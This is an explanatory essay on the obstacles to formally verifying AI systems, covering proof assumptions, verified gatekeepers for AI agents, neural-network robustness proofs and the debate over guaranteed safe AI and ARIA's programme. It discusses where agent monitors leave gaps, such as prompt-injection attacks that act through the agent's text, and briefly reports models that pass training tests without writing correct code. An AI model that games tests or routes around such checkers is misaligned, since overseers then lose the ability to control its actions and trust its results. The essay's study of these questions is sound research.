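# Practical obstacles to deploying formally verified AI systems

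## What is proved when an AI system is called verified

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification for every input the proof covers. The field began with ordinary software and hardware, which account for its best-known results, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert C compiler. Both have machine-checked proofs. More recently, people have applied the same methods to AI. Some prove properties of neural networks. Others place a small verified program between an AI agent and the tools it can use, or have a language model write software together with a proof that the software is correct. The proposal known as guaranteed safe AI would rely on such proofs for the safety of very capable systems.

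A proof establishes one particular statement, but people who call an AI system "verified" usually don't say what that statement is. It helps to start with a case small enough that we can write the statement out in full.

### A payment checker and its theorem

Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a language model connected to a payment tool, pay its invoices. Nobody can predict what the agent will do with every invoice, especially if somebody has hidden instructions in one. So the company puts a small program, the checker, between the agent and the bank. The checker receives each payment the agent proposes and either passes it to the bank or refuses it. It must block any single payment above 500 euros that a person has not approved.

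Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a gateway that sits between agents and their tools and applies rules written in a language called Cedar. The gateway refuses every request that no rule permits. The first example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* lets only a user named John use a refund tool, with a limit of $500. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that a language model can affect the outside world only through the software that carries out its tool calls, so one can treat the model as untrusted and put the control at that point.

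To prove anything, the company first needs a specification, the precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Here it is:

*For every payment p that the bank carries out, amount(p) ≤ 500 or approved(p).*

"Approved" also needs a definition. Here, a payment is approved if the company's records contain a named employee's approval for that exact payment, with the same amount and payee, and no earlier payment has used that approval.

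The checker's program allows any payment of 500 or less. For a larger payment, it looks for a matching unused approval. If it finds one, it marks the approval as used and allows the payment. Otherwise, it refuses. The proof covers the only two cases in which the program allows a payment. In one, the amount is at most 500, and in the other, a matching unused approval exists. Both cases satisfy the specification, so the checker allows only payments that satisfy it, whatever the agent proposes.

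Getting from the checker to the company's bank account takes one more step, an induction over the payment history. Before the first payment, the account has no forbidden payment on it. Suppose it has none after *n* payments. Payment *n* + 1 went through the checker and the checker allowed it, so it was small or approved, and the account still has no forbidden payment on it. This gives a theorem for histories of any length:

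*In every run in which the assumptions hold, no single payment above 500 euros leaves the account without approval.*

The assumptions slipped in during the induction. Three of them matter most here:

- **Every payment reaches the checker.** The induction took it that payment *n* + 1 "went through the checker", and nothing in the checker's own code makes that true.
- **Amounts are reported truly.** The checker compares a number in a request with 500, while the theorem is about money that the bank moves.
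- **The compiled program matches the proved one.** The proof is about source code, or a mathematical model of it, and the computer runs machine code that a compiler produced.

These three are environment assumptions, which are things the proof takes for granted about the world, the hardware or other software. The payment theorem needs others too, such as the assumption that the approval records are genuine.

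Real systems rely on the same assumptions. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) explicitly states the first two for its agent checker: every consequential tool call must pass through the checker, and the checker's observations must reflect the environment faithfully. AWS's gateway likewise controls only the tool traffic routed through it. On the second assumption, AWS separates facts the model cannot alter, such as a customer's tier in an identity token, from values the model supplies in its tool call, such as order quantities.

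Cedar illustrates the third assumption. The proofs are about a model of Cedar written in Lean, a programming language that is also a tool for writing and checking proofs, but the code that customers run is written in Rust. According to Lean's account of the project, the model is about ten times smaller than the production code. AWS relies on tests, not a proof, to check that the production code matches the model. It feeds both of them millions of random inputs and compares the outputs, a method called differential testing, and releases a new version only if the model, proofs and tests are up to date.

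### The general form of the claim

Strip out the payments and the theorem has this shape:

*For every run r of the model M: if A(r), then S(r).*

*S* is the specification, *A* is the set of assumptions about the environment, and *M* is a mathematical description of the system. A run is one complete course of events that *M* allows. In words, if the assumptions hold, every run of the modelled system satisfies the specification.

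If an assumption fails in some run, the theorem gives no information about that run, though the payment might still be fine. Since *M* is a description, a real system can also do things that *M* leaves out. For the payment checker, *M* can be small because the specification covers only amounts and approvals. A specification about harm to people would need a much larger *M*, including a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.

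The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. The seL4 developers list theirs in *What the Proofs Assume*. Their proof covers the C code and, on some processor architectures, the binary code. On those architectures the compiler does not have to be trusted, because an automatic tool verifies its output. The trusted base still includes about 340 lines of ARM assembly, about 1,200 lines of boot code, and the hardware, which must behave as the formal model predicts. Devices that write directly to memory must be absent or well behaved. The proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the model, which do not include timing.

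Someone who wants to trust the kernel can examine the few specific items on this list instead of many thousands of lines of code. The developers add two assumptions of a different kind, that the logic is consistent and that the proof tool checked this proof correctly, but they think these are much less likely to cause trouble: "If you are worried about the proof, be worried about the assumptions".

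A checker for AI agents tends to have more components that must be trusted, because more software connects the agent's behaviour to the formal rule. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes a monitor for agents that run shell commands. The monitor runs each command in an isolated copy of the file system, works out from the system calls what the command did, and keeps the result only if a policy written in Lean permits it. Policy authors can prove properties of action sequences of any length, for example that no network access occurs after a sensitive file is read. The trusted base consists of the operating-system kernel, the layer that traces system calls, the file-system overlay, the network proxy, the code that turns system calls into abstract actions, and Lean's proof kernel, compiler and runtime.

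### Proof against testing

The company should test its checker, but each test covers only one case. Amounts in cents up to a million euros already give a hundred million values, and each can arrive after any history of earlier payments and approvals, so no finite set of tests can cover every case. The proof by cases above covered them all in a few lines because it was written for an arbitrary amount. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who has worked on both testing and proof, cites Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none.

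Testing has some advantages over proof. Donaldson never gave up formal methods entirely, but for the last decade he has worked mainly on software testing and fuzzing, which means running a program on very many generated inputs to find crashes and errors. He came to favour fuzzing because it worked on projects with millions of lines of code and found bugs that developers quickly fixed. A test also checks the program as it actually runs, including the compiler and hardware, which a proof about source code assumes work correctly. Teams that use proofs therefore continue to test. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* reports that AWS engineers built an authorization engine with proofs in the Dafny language, compiled it to Java, and compared its behaviour with 10<sup>15</sup> samples from production before deploying it.

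### Who checks the proof

A long proof on paper can contain mistakes, so verification relies on software to check it. Two families of tools do most of this checking.

With a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, a person or an AI writes the argument in a formal language, and a small core program called the kernel checks every step. In *Proofs in the Wild*, a talk from the research firm Galois, Dodds (2024) describes this as guessing and checking. Finding a proof takes a lot of work and is hard to audit, but this step doesn't need to be trusted. The checking step does, and it is deterministic and takes little work. His diagram also places the specification and the world model among the parts that must be trusted, because no checker can establish whether they describe what people wanted.

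Proof assistants can handle arguments of almost any intricacy, but the proofs can be much longer than the code they verify. According to Donaldson, seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and around 165,000 lines of proof relating that code to its specification. CompCert has more than five lines of proof for each line of compiler code.

The other family uses an SMT solver, a program that automatically searches for a proof of a logical formula or a counterexample to it. In Dafny, a programmer annotates the code with conditions that must hold before and after each function runs. Dafny turns the code and annotations into formulas and passes them to the solver.

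For the payment checker, the solver would look for an amount *a* and approval status *b* that make the program answer "allow" when *a* is above 500 and *b* is false. The program allows a payment only if *a* ≤ 500 or *b* is true. The first condition contradicts *a* being above 500 and the second contradicts *b* being false, so no such values exist and the property holds. If the programmer had typed 5,000 instead of 500, the solver would have returned a counterexample, perhaps *a* = 501 with no approval. The programmer writes no proof in either case.

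Most interesting questions about programs with unbounded data are undecidable, so no algorithm can answer them all, and SMT solvers fall back on heuristics that sometimes run out of time. The solvers are also large programs, and an ordinary SMT-based verifier accepts their answers without checking them, whereas a proof assistant's kernel checks each step. seL4's developers, who use both, say that the solvers Z3 and SONOLAR do not give the same level of assurance as the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

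Either way, the arrangement suits AI well because a language model can propose a proof and, as Donaldson points out, a wrong proposal does no harm beyond wasting time, provided the checker works correctly.

### Three things called a verified AI system

People use "verified AI" for at least three arrangements, and the theorem is about a different object in each.

**A neural network with a proved property.** The theorem is about a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training rather than written code. The network is a function *f* from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives the standard form of the claim: for all inputs **x** in a set *X*, the output *f*(**x**) has property ψ. The property researchers study most is local robustness. For an image **x**₀ that the network classifies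 correctly, *X* contains every image that differs from **x**₀ by at most some small amount ε, and the claim is that the network gives all of them the same label as **x**₀.

The field holds a yearly competition on such claims. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that each task in the 2026 round consisted of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. A tool could prove the property, produce a counterexample, or give up. A correct answer earned 10 points, and a wrong one incurred a 150-point penalty.

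In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. They also point out that the usual proofs treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, while a deployed network computes with rounded ones.

A robustness theorem covers the neighbourhood of one image. A second image requires a new verification run, and no theorem covers images far from those already checked.

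**An untrusted AI behind a verified checker.** A verified checker is a small program, proved correct, that accepts or rejects the outputs or actions of an untrusted component. The payment system is an example. The proof assumes nothing about the untrusted component, so it would still hold if the agent were replaced by a better model or a hostile one.

LeanGuard is a fuller version of the payment checker. It intercepts each tool call, takes a snapshot of the real database, and evaluates rules about the current state and the history. It allows a call only if at least one applicable permit holds, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and all of these were evaluated without error. Sankar and colleagues proved that every call LeanGuard allows satisfies an independent logical definition of the policy. For simulated customer service in retail, air travel and telecoms, the policies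 came to 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean. Agents without the guard executed at least 33 calls that those rules forbid, and agents with it executed none.

The theorem's guarantee covers only tool calls, so an agent can still do harm through what it writes to a customer. In a separate test, attacks of that type succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel episodes with the guard and 41.0% without it.

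**When an AI writes ordinary software with a proof**, the theorem is about that software. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a typical acceptance rule. The system accepts a candidate program only if Lean confirms every proof obligation in a complete file that contains no commands to skip a proof. Other tools may give the model hints and error messages, but these never count as evidence. Once Lean has accepted the program, it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote it.

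Donaldson's own project, Keystone, plans to use AI in this way to build the software that serves language models to users. That software has an unusually clear specification, because a language model computes its next token (the next fragment of text) as a definite mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. The aim is to prove that the fast, heavily optimised code computes this function. If the project succeeds, users will know that they are getting the model's real output, but the proof will not show whether that output is true or harmless.

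### Where the obstacles enter

In the payment example, practical obstacles arise at several points. Whoever writes the rule may get it wrong, as in AWS's refund example, where the prose allows "$500 or less" but the formal rule allows only amounts below 500. To read amounts from scanned invoices, the checker needs a neural network, and nobody has a formula for what counts as reading an invoice correctly. When the company adds a second currency, the program changes and someone has to repair the old proof, which is called proof maintenance. If an older payroll script pays directly from the same bank account, the company has to reroute it through the checker before the first assumption holds. Finally, a bug in the proof assistant's kernel could let a false theorem through, and a bug in the compiler could turn a correct checker into a program that approves a payment of 501 euros.

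## The view that the obstacles rule out strong guarantees

Some people who know formal methods well think the most ambitious proposals for verified AI won't work, at least not soon. They recommend verification for ordinary software, and some of them build tools for it. But they reject the idea that a proof could guarantee that a powerful AI system will never help somebody release a virus, or never escape human control.

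These critics are answering strong claims. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) describe how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work) that provably meets requirements written by people. They call this the only path that guarantees control. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk that December, Tegmark (2023) explained that by "provable" he meant that the laws of physics would make the harm impossible. In one of Tegmark and Omohundro's scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make its DNA and spread it with drones. Proofs would stop the plot at every stage, because neither the DNA synthesis machine nor the drones would operate without a proof of safety.

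*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more general framework. It combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Most of the sceptics' case is about the proof's dependence on that model.

### Proofs about symbols and claims about the world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the most detailed reply to both papers. He first argues that proving a drone can't crash, or that a DNA synthesis machine can't make smallpox, would be worth a lot of money even if nobody were worried about AI. If such proofs were remotely practical, some should already exist, and he says none do.

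Existing proofs cover only some of the ways a system can fail. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, it relied on a computer system that engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had checked with a verification tool called PropCheck. The tool explores every state a design can reach, so it can rule out design errors for all legal inputs. It could not prove that the landing would succeed, because a short circuit or a defective transistor could still have ended the mission. Dickson adds that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

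His first challenge, which generalises from this case, is that proofs work on symbol systems, while an AI system acts in the world. He takes autonomous vehicles as the test because they use machine learning, lives depend on them and companies have strong reasons to pay for guarantees. No car comes with a proof that it won't crash. Verification helps with properties of the onboard software, but the car's model of the road is an approximation. He quotes Sanjit Seshia, also one of Dalrymple's co-authors, on how uncertain even the number of other road users can be, apart from the difficulty of specifying what the car should perceive. He concludes that we can at best obtain guarantees about rough approximations of physical behaviour, over short periods.

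How much Dickson's argument rules out depends on what counts as a guarantee. One commenter replied with the example of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft that the US aviation regulator has deployed and that Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues partly verified in 2015. Their proof covers the physical motion of aircraft, but it assumes that the planes respond correctly to the system's instructions and have no mechanical faults, so it is conditional in the same way as the payment theorem. Dickson is right that nobody has an unconditional proof about a physical system, but conditional proofs exist, and their usefulness depends on how often their assumptions fail.

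Because programs run on physical machines, verified software faces the same challenge, though less severely. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory cells over and over until bits in neighbouring cells flip. A payment checker with a flawless proof could then approve 501 euros. This example comes from Omohundro, who uses it to argue for proofs that also cover the hardware.

Agustin Martinez Suñe made a different objection, that Dalrymple and colleagues never promised a failure rate of zero. Their framework allows a proved upper bound on the probability of harm. Dickson replied that a DNA machine which makes a bioweapon 1% of the time would achieve little when one failure is a catastrophe and people are trying to cause it. The strength of that reply depends on the number, since a proved bound of one in a billion would be far more useful. More persuasively, he suspects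 that accepting some risk wouldn't make the modelling much easier, because even a weak bound would need nearly as detailed a model of the AI and its surroundings as a strong one.

### Threats that nobody can model yet

The second challenge is that the most serious threats involve people, and people are too complicated to model. Dickson thinks the only precise way to learn whether a virus with a given genome would harm humans is to simulate the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, which had two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells.

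He thinks misinformation is an even harder case. Someone modeling a chatbot's answer doesn't know whether the reader will post it online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, so they can't tell whose mind to model. Misinformation also has no agreed definition, since a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context. He concludes that we will not get strong proofs against threats that are hard to model formally, which include most or all of the most important ones.

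Dickson's third challenge is that even a perfect simulation needs data on the initial state of the world. A team at Google spent years mapping one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map takes up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would take up about 1.4 million petabytes. People had corrected only a few hundred of the map's roughly 57,000 cells by hand, and one of the scientists thought a complete brain map was unlikely for decades. Dickson concludes that the data needed for strong guarantees won't be available in the near term for most AI threats.

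Neither problem matters much for the payment checker, whose small model starts from records that a computer can read exactly.

For the physical cases, the best reply is that a crude model can still support a proof. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) explains this idea, which formal methods researchers call sound overapproximation. Let *R* be the set of runs the real system can produce and *M* the set of runs the model allows. If *R* lies inside *M*, and every run in *M* is safe, then every run in *R* is safe. For example, the model can allow every temperature below 50 instead of predicting the exact one, and the proof still works if all those temperatures are acceptable. The proof then doesn't need precise starting data either.

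The drawback is that a cruder model contains more runs, some of which will be unsafe even when the real system is safe. In the extreme case, a model that allows every run is sound, but nothing useful about the system can be proved from it.

Ammann applies this to viruses. She says we can show that a virus can't infect people without simulating a body. We can check each protein the virus encodes against each protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair could let the virus in. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she grants that her broader biosecurity plan is too hard for current technology.

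I think this shows that the question doesn't require whole-body simulation, though her test covers only one route to harm. Dickson also mentions that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a sequence directly into human cells, which doesn't require a virus that can enter them by itself. His conclusion about the near term still holds. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the other main sceptic, was blunter in a comment on Ammann's essay, calling it "risible" to claim that overapproximations can be both sound and informative enough to be useful.

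### Later AI, and the machine in front of us

Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI itself to do much of the work. Dickson's fourth challenge is that AI will not help enough with the hard steps, which he says are modelling the world and writing the specification. He accepted in 2024 that AI would get better at the later step of proving theorems, and it has. But he argues that AGI would be about as capable as an expert human, and experts have already spent millions of hours on physics, biology and proof systems without coming close to what is needed. He therefore expects major help only from superintelligence, if at all, and thinks that would come too late.

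The comparison with past effort is the weak part of this argument. A million copies of an expert-level system, running day and night, would do 24 million hours of work in one day. They could not speed up measurement so easily, and Dickson's own brain-mapping example suggests that much of the difficulty lies there.

The fifth challenge is confirming that a physical machine matches the design the proof covers, and it would remain even if everyone accepted the proof. For example, a correct proof that a design for a DNA synthesis machine is safe doesn't show that a particular machine follows that design, with no back door or manufacturing defect. Checking might require taking the machine apart, and giving inspectors that much access creates its own security risks. Dickson concludes that proofs about deployed systems will need intensive and continuous physical inspection, which he doubts the leading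 AI companies would accept. That undercuts an advantage Dalrymple and colleagues claim for their approach, that parties who don't trust each other could all check the same proof.

This challenge applies to software more directly than the other four do. A person using a chatbot over the internet can't see what the provider is running. Even if Donaldson's Keystone project proves that its code for serving language models is correct, the user will still need a way to know that the provider is running that code.

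### Hatfield-Dodds on weights, world models and verified tools

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a testing library that checks Python programs against stated properties by trying many generated inputs, and which he estimates a million developers use. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he likes formal verification and wants it to be one of several safety methods. He then examines three reasons people give for relying on it and argues that none is enough.

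One is that we could verify the AI model directly. He replies that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for the tools to verify usefully, and that proofs that treat its rounded numbers as exact are irrelevant to the real model. Few people dispute his point about size. Omohundro, answering him in the discussion of Ammann's essay, agreed that current methods are unlikely to be practical for transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models.

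Hatfield-Dodds thinks the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues moves the problem without solving it, since somebody still has to convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent that time listing the possible harms and asking directly how each could happen. He says proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology; we don't yet know what all of our own DNA does.

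The last proposal is that AI should write verified software, and that people should use this software in place of generally capable AI. He favours the software but calls the restriction uncompetitive, because explicit programs will not outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. Learned systems will therefore still do some of the work, and the risks of that work will remain. This objection would hold even if proofs took no effort to produce.

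He also calls the restriction unstable, because somebody will turn the "tool" into an agent with one line of code. They will ask it which action would be best, have it write the answer as commands for a robot, and run those commands in a loop.

This objection seems right about replacing machine learning with verified programs. It is less damaging to the arrangement in the payment example, where the checker sits inside a loop that already exists. Omohundro also made this reply. He calls such checkers gatekeepers, and in his version the AI must supply a proof with each action it proposes.

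Competitiveness then depends on how many tasks have a specification worth checking. In the discussion of Ammann's essay, one participant asked what fraction of economically valuable work such tasks make up, and nobody there gave a figure.

### Proving a program harmless to everything else

Another objection came from a commenter on Dickson's essay who describes himself as a great proponent of code that carries its own proof. He says we can prove that a program has no buffer overflows (writes past the end of a block of memory), or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. He adds that proving its complete intended behaviour is harder but within reach of existing techniques, and would also protect it against a great many attacks.

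To prove that a program will never harm somebody else's computer, we would need to know about every bug in every system it might contact. Somewhere on the internet, for example, a server is running an old version of MySQL with an undiscovered bug that a particular sequence of ordinary requests will trigger. We can't prove that the program never sends that sequence unless we know about the bug.

It helps to write the two claims next to each other:

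*For every input, the program P does what its owner specified.*

*For every system E that P can affect, P never damages E.*

The first claim requires a model of *P*, and the second also requires a model of every *E*. If *E* can be any system, the second claim is false for every program that sends messages, because for any message there could be a server that crashes on receiving it. A program that affects nothing would satisfy the second claim, but it would be useless.

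Unlike most of Dickson's arguments, this one applies even when everything involved is software. It is a problem for any plan to certify an AI agent, or the code it writes, as harmless in general, but not for the payment theorem, which is about one account.

One way around this is to verify the server instead. If the owner of *E* proves that no sequence of requests can damage it, it no longer matters what *P* sends. This is close to what Omohundro says he wants, which is infrastructure that can withstand attacks by AI. But it works only for systems that somebody can rebuild. Old servers will stay in use for years, and the human body was not designed to a specification.

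### Omohundro's reply and the rejoinders

Omohundro accepted many of Dickson's individual points but not his conclusion. To the common objection that no algorithm can verify all programs, he replied that none needs to, because engineers can design AI systems to be easy to verify. For example, if they can't prove a bound on how long a search will take, they can add a time limit and a safe fallback, which makes the bound trivial to prove.

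Omohundro gave the same kind of answer about DNA. He says he and Tegmark meant for a biosafety board to approve a list of sequences, never for a machine to work out which ones are harmful. The machine would make only sequences carrying the board's digital signature, and its hardware would erase its keys if someone tampered with it. The specification would then be about signatures, so checking it wouldn't require simulating human bodies.

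The sceptics' broader reading of the 2023 paper is understandable, since the paper describes designs that are "provably safe for humans". Still, the narrower version avoids Dickson's second and third challenges. It relies on the board to decide which sequences are dangerous, and on the tamper sensors to address his fifth challenge, whether the physical machine is the one described in the proof.

Dickson wrote that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Omohundro replied that we do have a complete theory of everyday physics, valid for energies below about 10<sup>11</sup> electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves fewer than 10 electronvolts.

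A critic answered that nobody could predict from that theory how water freezes under pressure without having seen experiments. Engineers use separate approximations for optical fibres, friction and fluids, many of them taken from measurements at the larger scale. Another participant defended the theory at length, but then said he probably agreed with the critic about formal verification. I think that is the right conclusion, because even complete fundamental laws don't supply a model that anyone can compute with.

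Omohundro argued more convincingly that proofs can often do without simulation. For example, a weight on a spring obeys *m* d²*x*/d*t*² = −*kx*. Its total energy *E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*² never changes, and the first term can't be negative, so |*x*| ≤ √(2*E*/*k*) for all time. His critic replied that neural networks are very unlikely to have such neat regularities. Omohundro agreed that the behaviour of intelligent systems is hard to predict in detail, but said that we can still set constraints on them and prove that they stay within them.

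Omohundro then argued that the world's five million bridges rarely fall down because engineers have design rules that work. If we write those rules in Lean, "this design follows the rules" becomes a theorem that anyone can check without trusting the engineer. Critics replied that the rules work because the people following them want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and still bring it down. Omohundro conceded that current engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary, and said that this was why we need proofs covering every attack available to a specified class of adversaries. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, by an advocate of verified software, supports the critics on this point, describing specifications for human values, and even for mechanical engineering, as the kind that an optimiser would exploit.

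In 2024 a container ship lost power and struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, and the bridge collapsed, killing six people. Omohundro saw this as a failure of safety engineering that provable design could help to prevent. Another commenter asked what exactly one would prove. The commenter argued that a proof based on a circuit diagram would assume that power supplies never fail, while a proof based on basic physics would be impossible to calculate. A proof at any level in between would cover only the threats that somebody thought to list. The same commenter suspected that such failures more often come from managers who cut corners, builders who make mistakes and crews who ignore the manual. Omohundro granted that proofs can't in general prevent physical failures, and said the aim was to bound their probability and limit the damage.

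### Where they stand now

Omohundro has narrowed his claims, at least compared with the language of 2023. He now emphasizes secure software, tamper-resistant hardware and gatekeepers, and he doesn't count judging DNA or finding bad intentions inside a neural network among the early uses. But he is no less confident, and in early 2025 he wrote that formal methods are underrated and that any safety approach that works against powerful AI will have to use them. Ammann has said she doesn't think the framework suits chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. She recommends it for things like electrical grids and supply chains.

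Some people who think AI is not yet safe enough also doubt that strong guarantees are possible. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, answers "No" and argues that a proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because we might be wrong about how the world works.

Neither Dickson nor Hatfield-Dodds appears to have published a change of mind. Hatfield-Dodds restated his view in early 2025, in a comment on Ammann's essay. He had attended the workshop where the guaranteed safe AI paper took shape and had been offered co-authorship. He complained that advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the method works, but all of near-future AI when arguing that it matters. He called the programme "vaporware". Another participant thought this was unfair, because the paper was less than a year old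 and several projects were under way to test it. Hatfield-Dodds had already said that a working demonstration would impress him, even if it meant losing a bet.

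## The view that AI will remove the obstacles by making proofs cheap

Proofs about software used to take so much work that very few projects could undertake one. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a 2025 essay from Galois, includes an old joke that the field's dominant technique was to have miserable graduate students search for proofs. The proof of the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), and a machine-checked proof of the Feit-Thompson theorem, a result in algebra, took six years.

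Optimists think AI will soon remove the effort of producing proofs, and that this effort causes most of the other obstacles. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* contains the plainest version of the argument. If AI can automate proofs, verification can scale, and defenders may then no longer have to find and patch each flaw before an attacker uses it. Some optimists extend the argument from software security to the control of very capable AI.

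### Finding a proof and checking one

Suppose a proof has 50 steps, with ten plausible moves at each step. That makes 10<sup>50</sup> possible sequences, far too many for any computer to try. But to check a finished proof, a computer only has to confirm that each of the 50 steps follows the rules.

Tegmark's argument depends on this asymmetry. He expects powerful AI to write tools and proofs too long for any person to understand, which he thinks is fine because people only need to understand the checker. One checker for the proof language Metamath is 350 lines of Python.

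Ma, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *ShannonProver*, divide the work in the same way. Their AI agents write proofs about encryption, and EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography, rejects the invalid ones. (This assumes that the checker has no bugs, and a bug in Lean's kernel did briefly let a false result through in summer 2026, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*.)

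This arrangement suits language models unusually well. A program finds their errors at once, where most of their work needs a person to do it, and returns a message the model can use for its next attempt. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, first author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, points out that a model rewarded in training for passing tests can learn to pass them without writing correct code. He thinks this is much harder to do with a proof checker, because the proof has to cover every case.

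All of this holds even if the AI is hostile, as long as someone else chooses the statement to prove. An AI that chooses its own statement could pick one that is easy to prove but useless.

### What guaranteed safe AI would prove

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want people to choose the statement to be proved. In the version Tegmark describes in his talk, a person writes a specification for an AI tool, and a powerful AI then produces the tool and a proof that it meets the specification.

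If no AI can write such a tool directly, Tegmark suggests that developers train a neural network on the task, have another AI work out which algorithm the network learned, and rewrite that algorithm as ordinary code that people can verify. He and Ziming Liu tried this with addition. They trained a small network to add binary numbers, used an automated method to extract a Python program from it, and proved in Dafny that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark called it a toy example. Addition has a short, exact rule to extract, but it isn't clear that reading a scanned invoice does. He replies that most of a large language model's parameters probably store facts, so the algorithms that need proofs may be a small part of the whole.

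Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) designed their framework, with its world model, safety specification and verifier, for AI that acts in the physical world. Harm is rarely impossible there, so the claim to be proved can be about probability:

*In the world model M, with the AI acting, the probability of ever reaching a harmful state is at most ε.*

Such a claim covers an unlimited stretch of time, so no number of simulations can establish it. But a proof can be short if somebody finds the right certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find and easy to check. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* lists several kinds.

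Suppose an AI controls the temperature of a cold store. In the world model, the temperature rises by one degree each minute with probability 1/3 and falls by one degree with probability 2/3. The goods spoil if it ever gets 10 degrees above its starting point. Let *t* be the number of degrees above the start, and take as the certificate the function *V*(*t*) = 2<sup>*t*−10</sup>. It is never negative, and it equals 1 when the goods spoil. After one minute it has either doubled or halved, so its average value is

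(1/3) · 2*V* + (2/3) · ½*V* = *V*.

So *V* never rises on average. It starts at 2<sup>−10</sup>, so the probability that it ever reaches 1 is at most 2<sup>−10</sup>. If the probability were any higher, the average would have to rise. The goods therefore have at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of ever spoiling.

Checking the certificate took one line of arithmetic. Nobody could write the function by hand for a power grid, so Ammann proposes training a neural network to serve as the certificate and checking it with a small trusted program.

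But the 1/3 came from the world model. If the true probability of a rise is 1/2, the store will eventually overheat with probability 1, and the proof will still be correct about the model. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help with inaccurate world models, the problem Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds care about most.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple got the chance to test the framework through a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the UK government. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the budget at £59 million.

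Under the original plan, one group of teams would build a language and platform for world models, specifications and proof certificates. A second would train specialised AI to use that platform, and a third would apply the results to physical systems, such as energy grids and supply chains. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers that check its actions against a proof.

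The second part ended before any team was selected. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple said he would more likely than not have selected no team. General-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and he now thought they would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to fund. ARIA moved the £18 million to the platform.

It then cancelled the second funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. The original plan was based on the assumption that dangerous AI might not become openly available, which ARIA now considers false. Ammann, who has taken over from Dalrymple as director, also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient to AI-assisted attacks. As of December 2026, it is backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million.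 The projects range from work on software that contains AI agents to work on code on millions of Android devices.

This history supports the optimists on one point: an expert in the field planned to spend £18 million on AI that could write proofs and models, then decided that the companies would build it anyway. But the change means that the programme has postponed its most ambitious test, in which an AI would run a physical system under a proved limit on harm. Ammann still wants to run that test, and the first-round projects on physical systems are continuing to their planned end. For one of them, researchers interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry as part of their work on mathematical models of its supply chains.

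### How far the cost has fallen

The 2025 Galois essay reports that AI slowed its author down, even though he wanted it to succeed. He asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to turn a paper he had co-written in 2009 into Lean. It got about halfway, writing 2,535 lines, and sometimes completed large tasks at the first attempt. It also made a few conceptual mistakes that Lean accepted, wrote them into its own comments, and later relied on those comments. Finding these mistakes took so long that he thought he would have finished sooner by hand.

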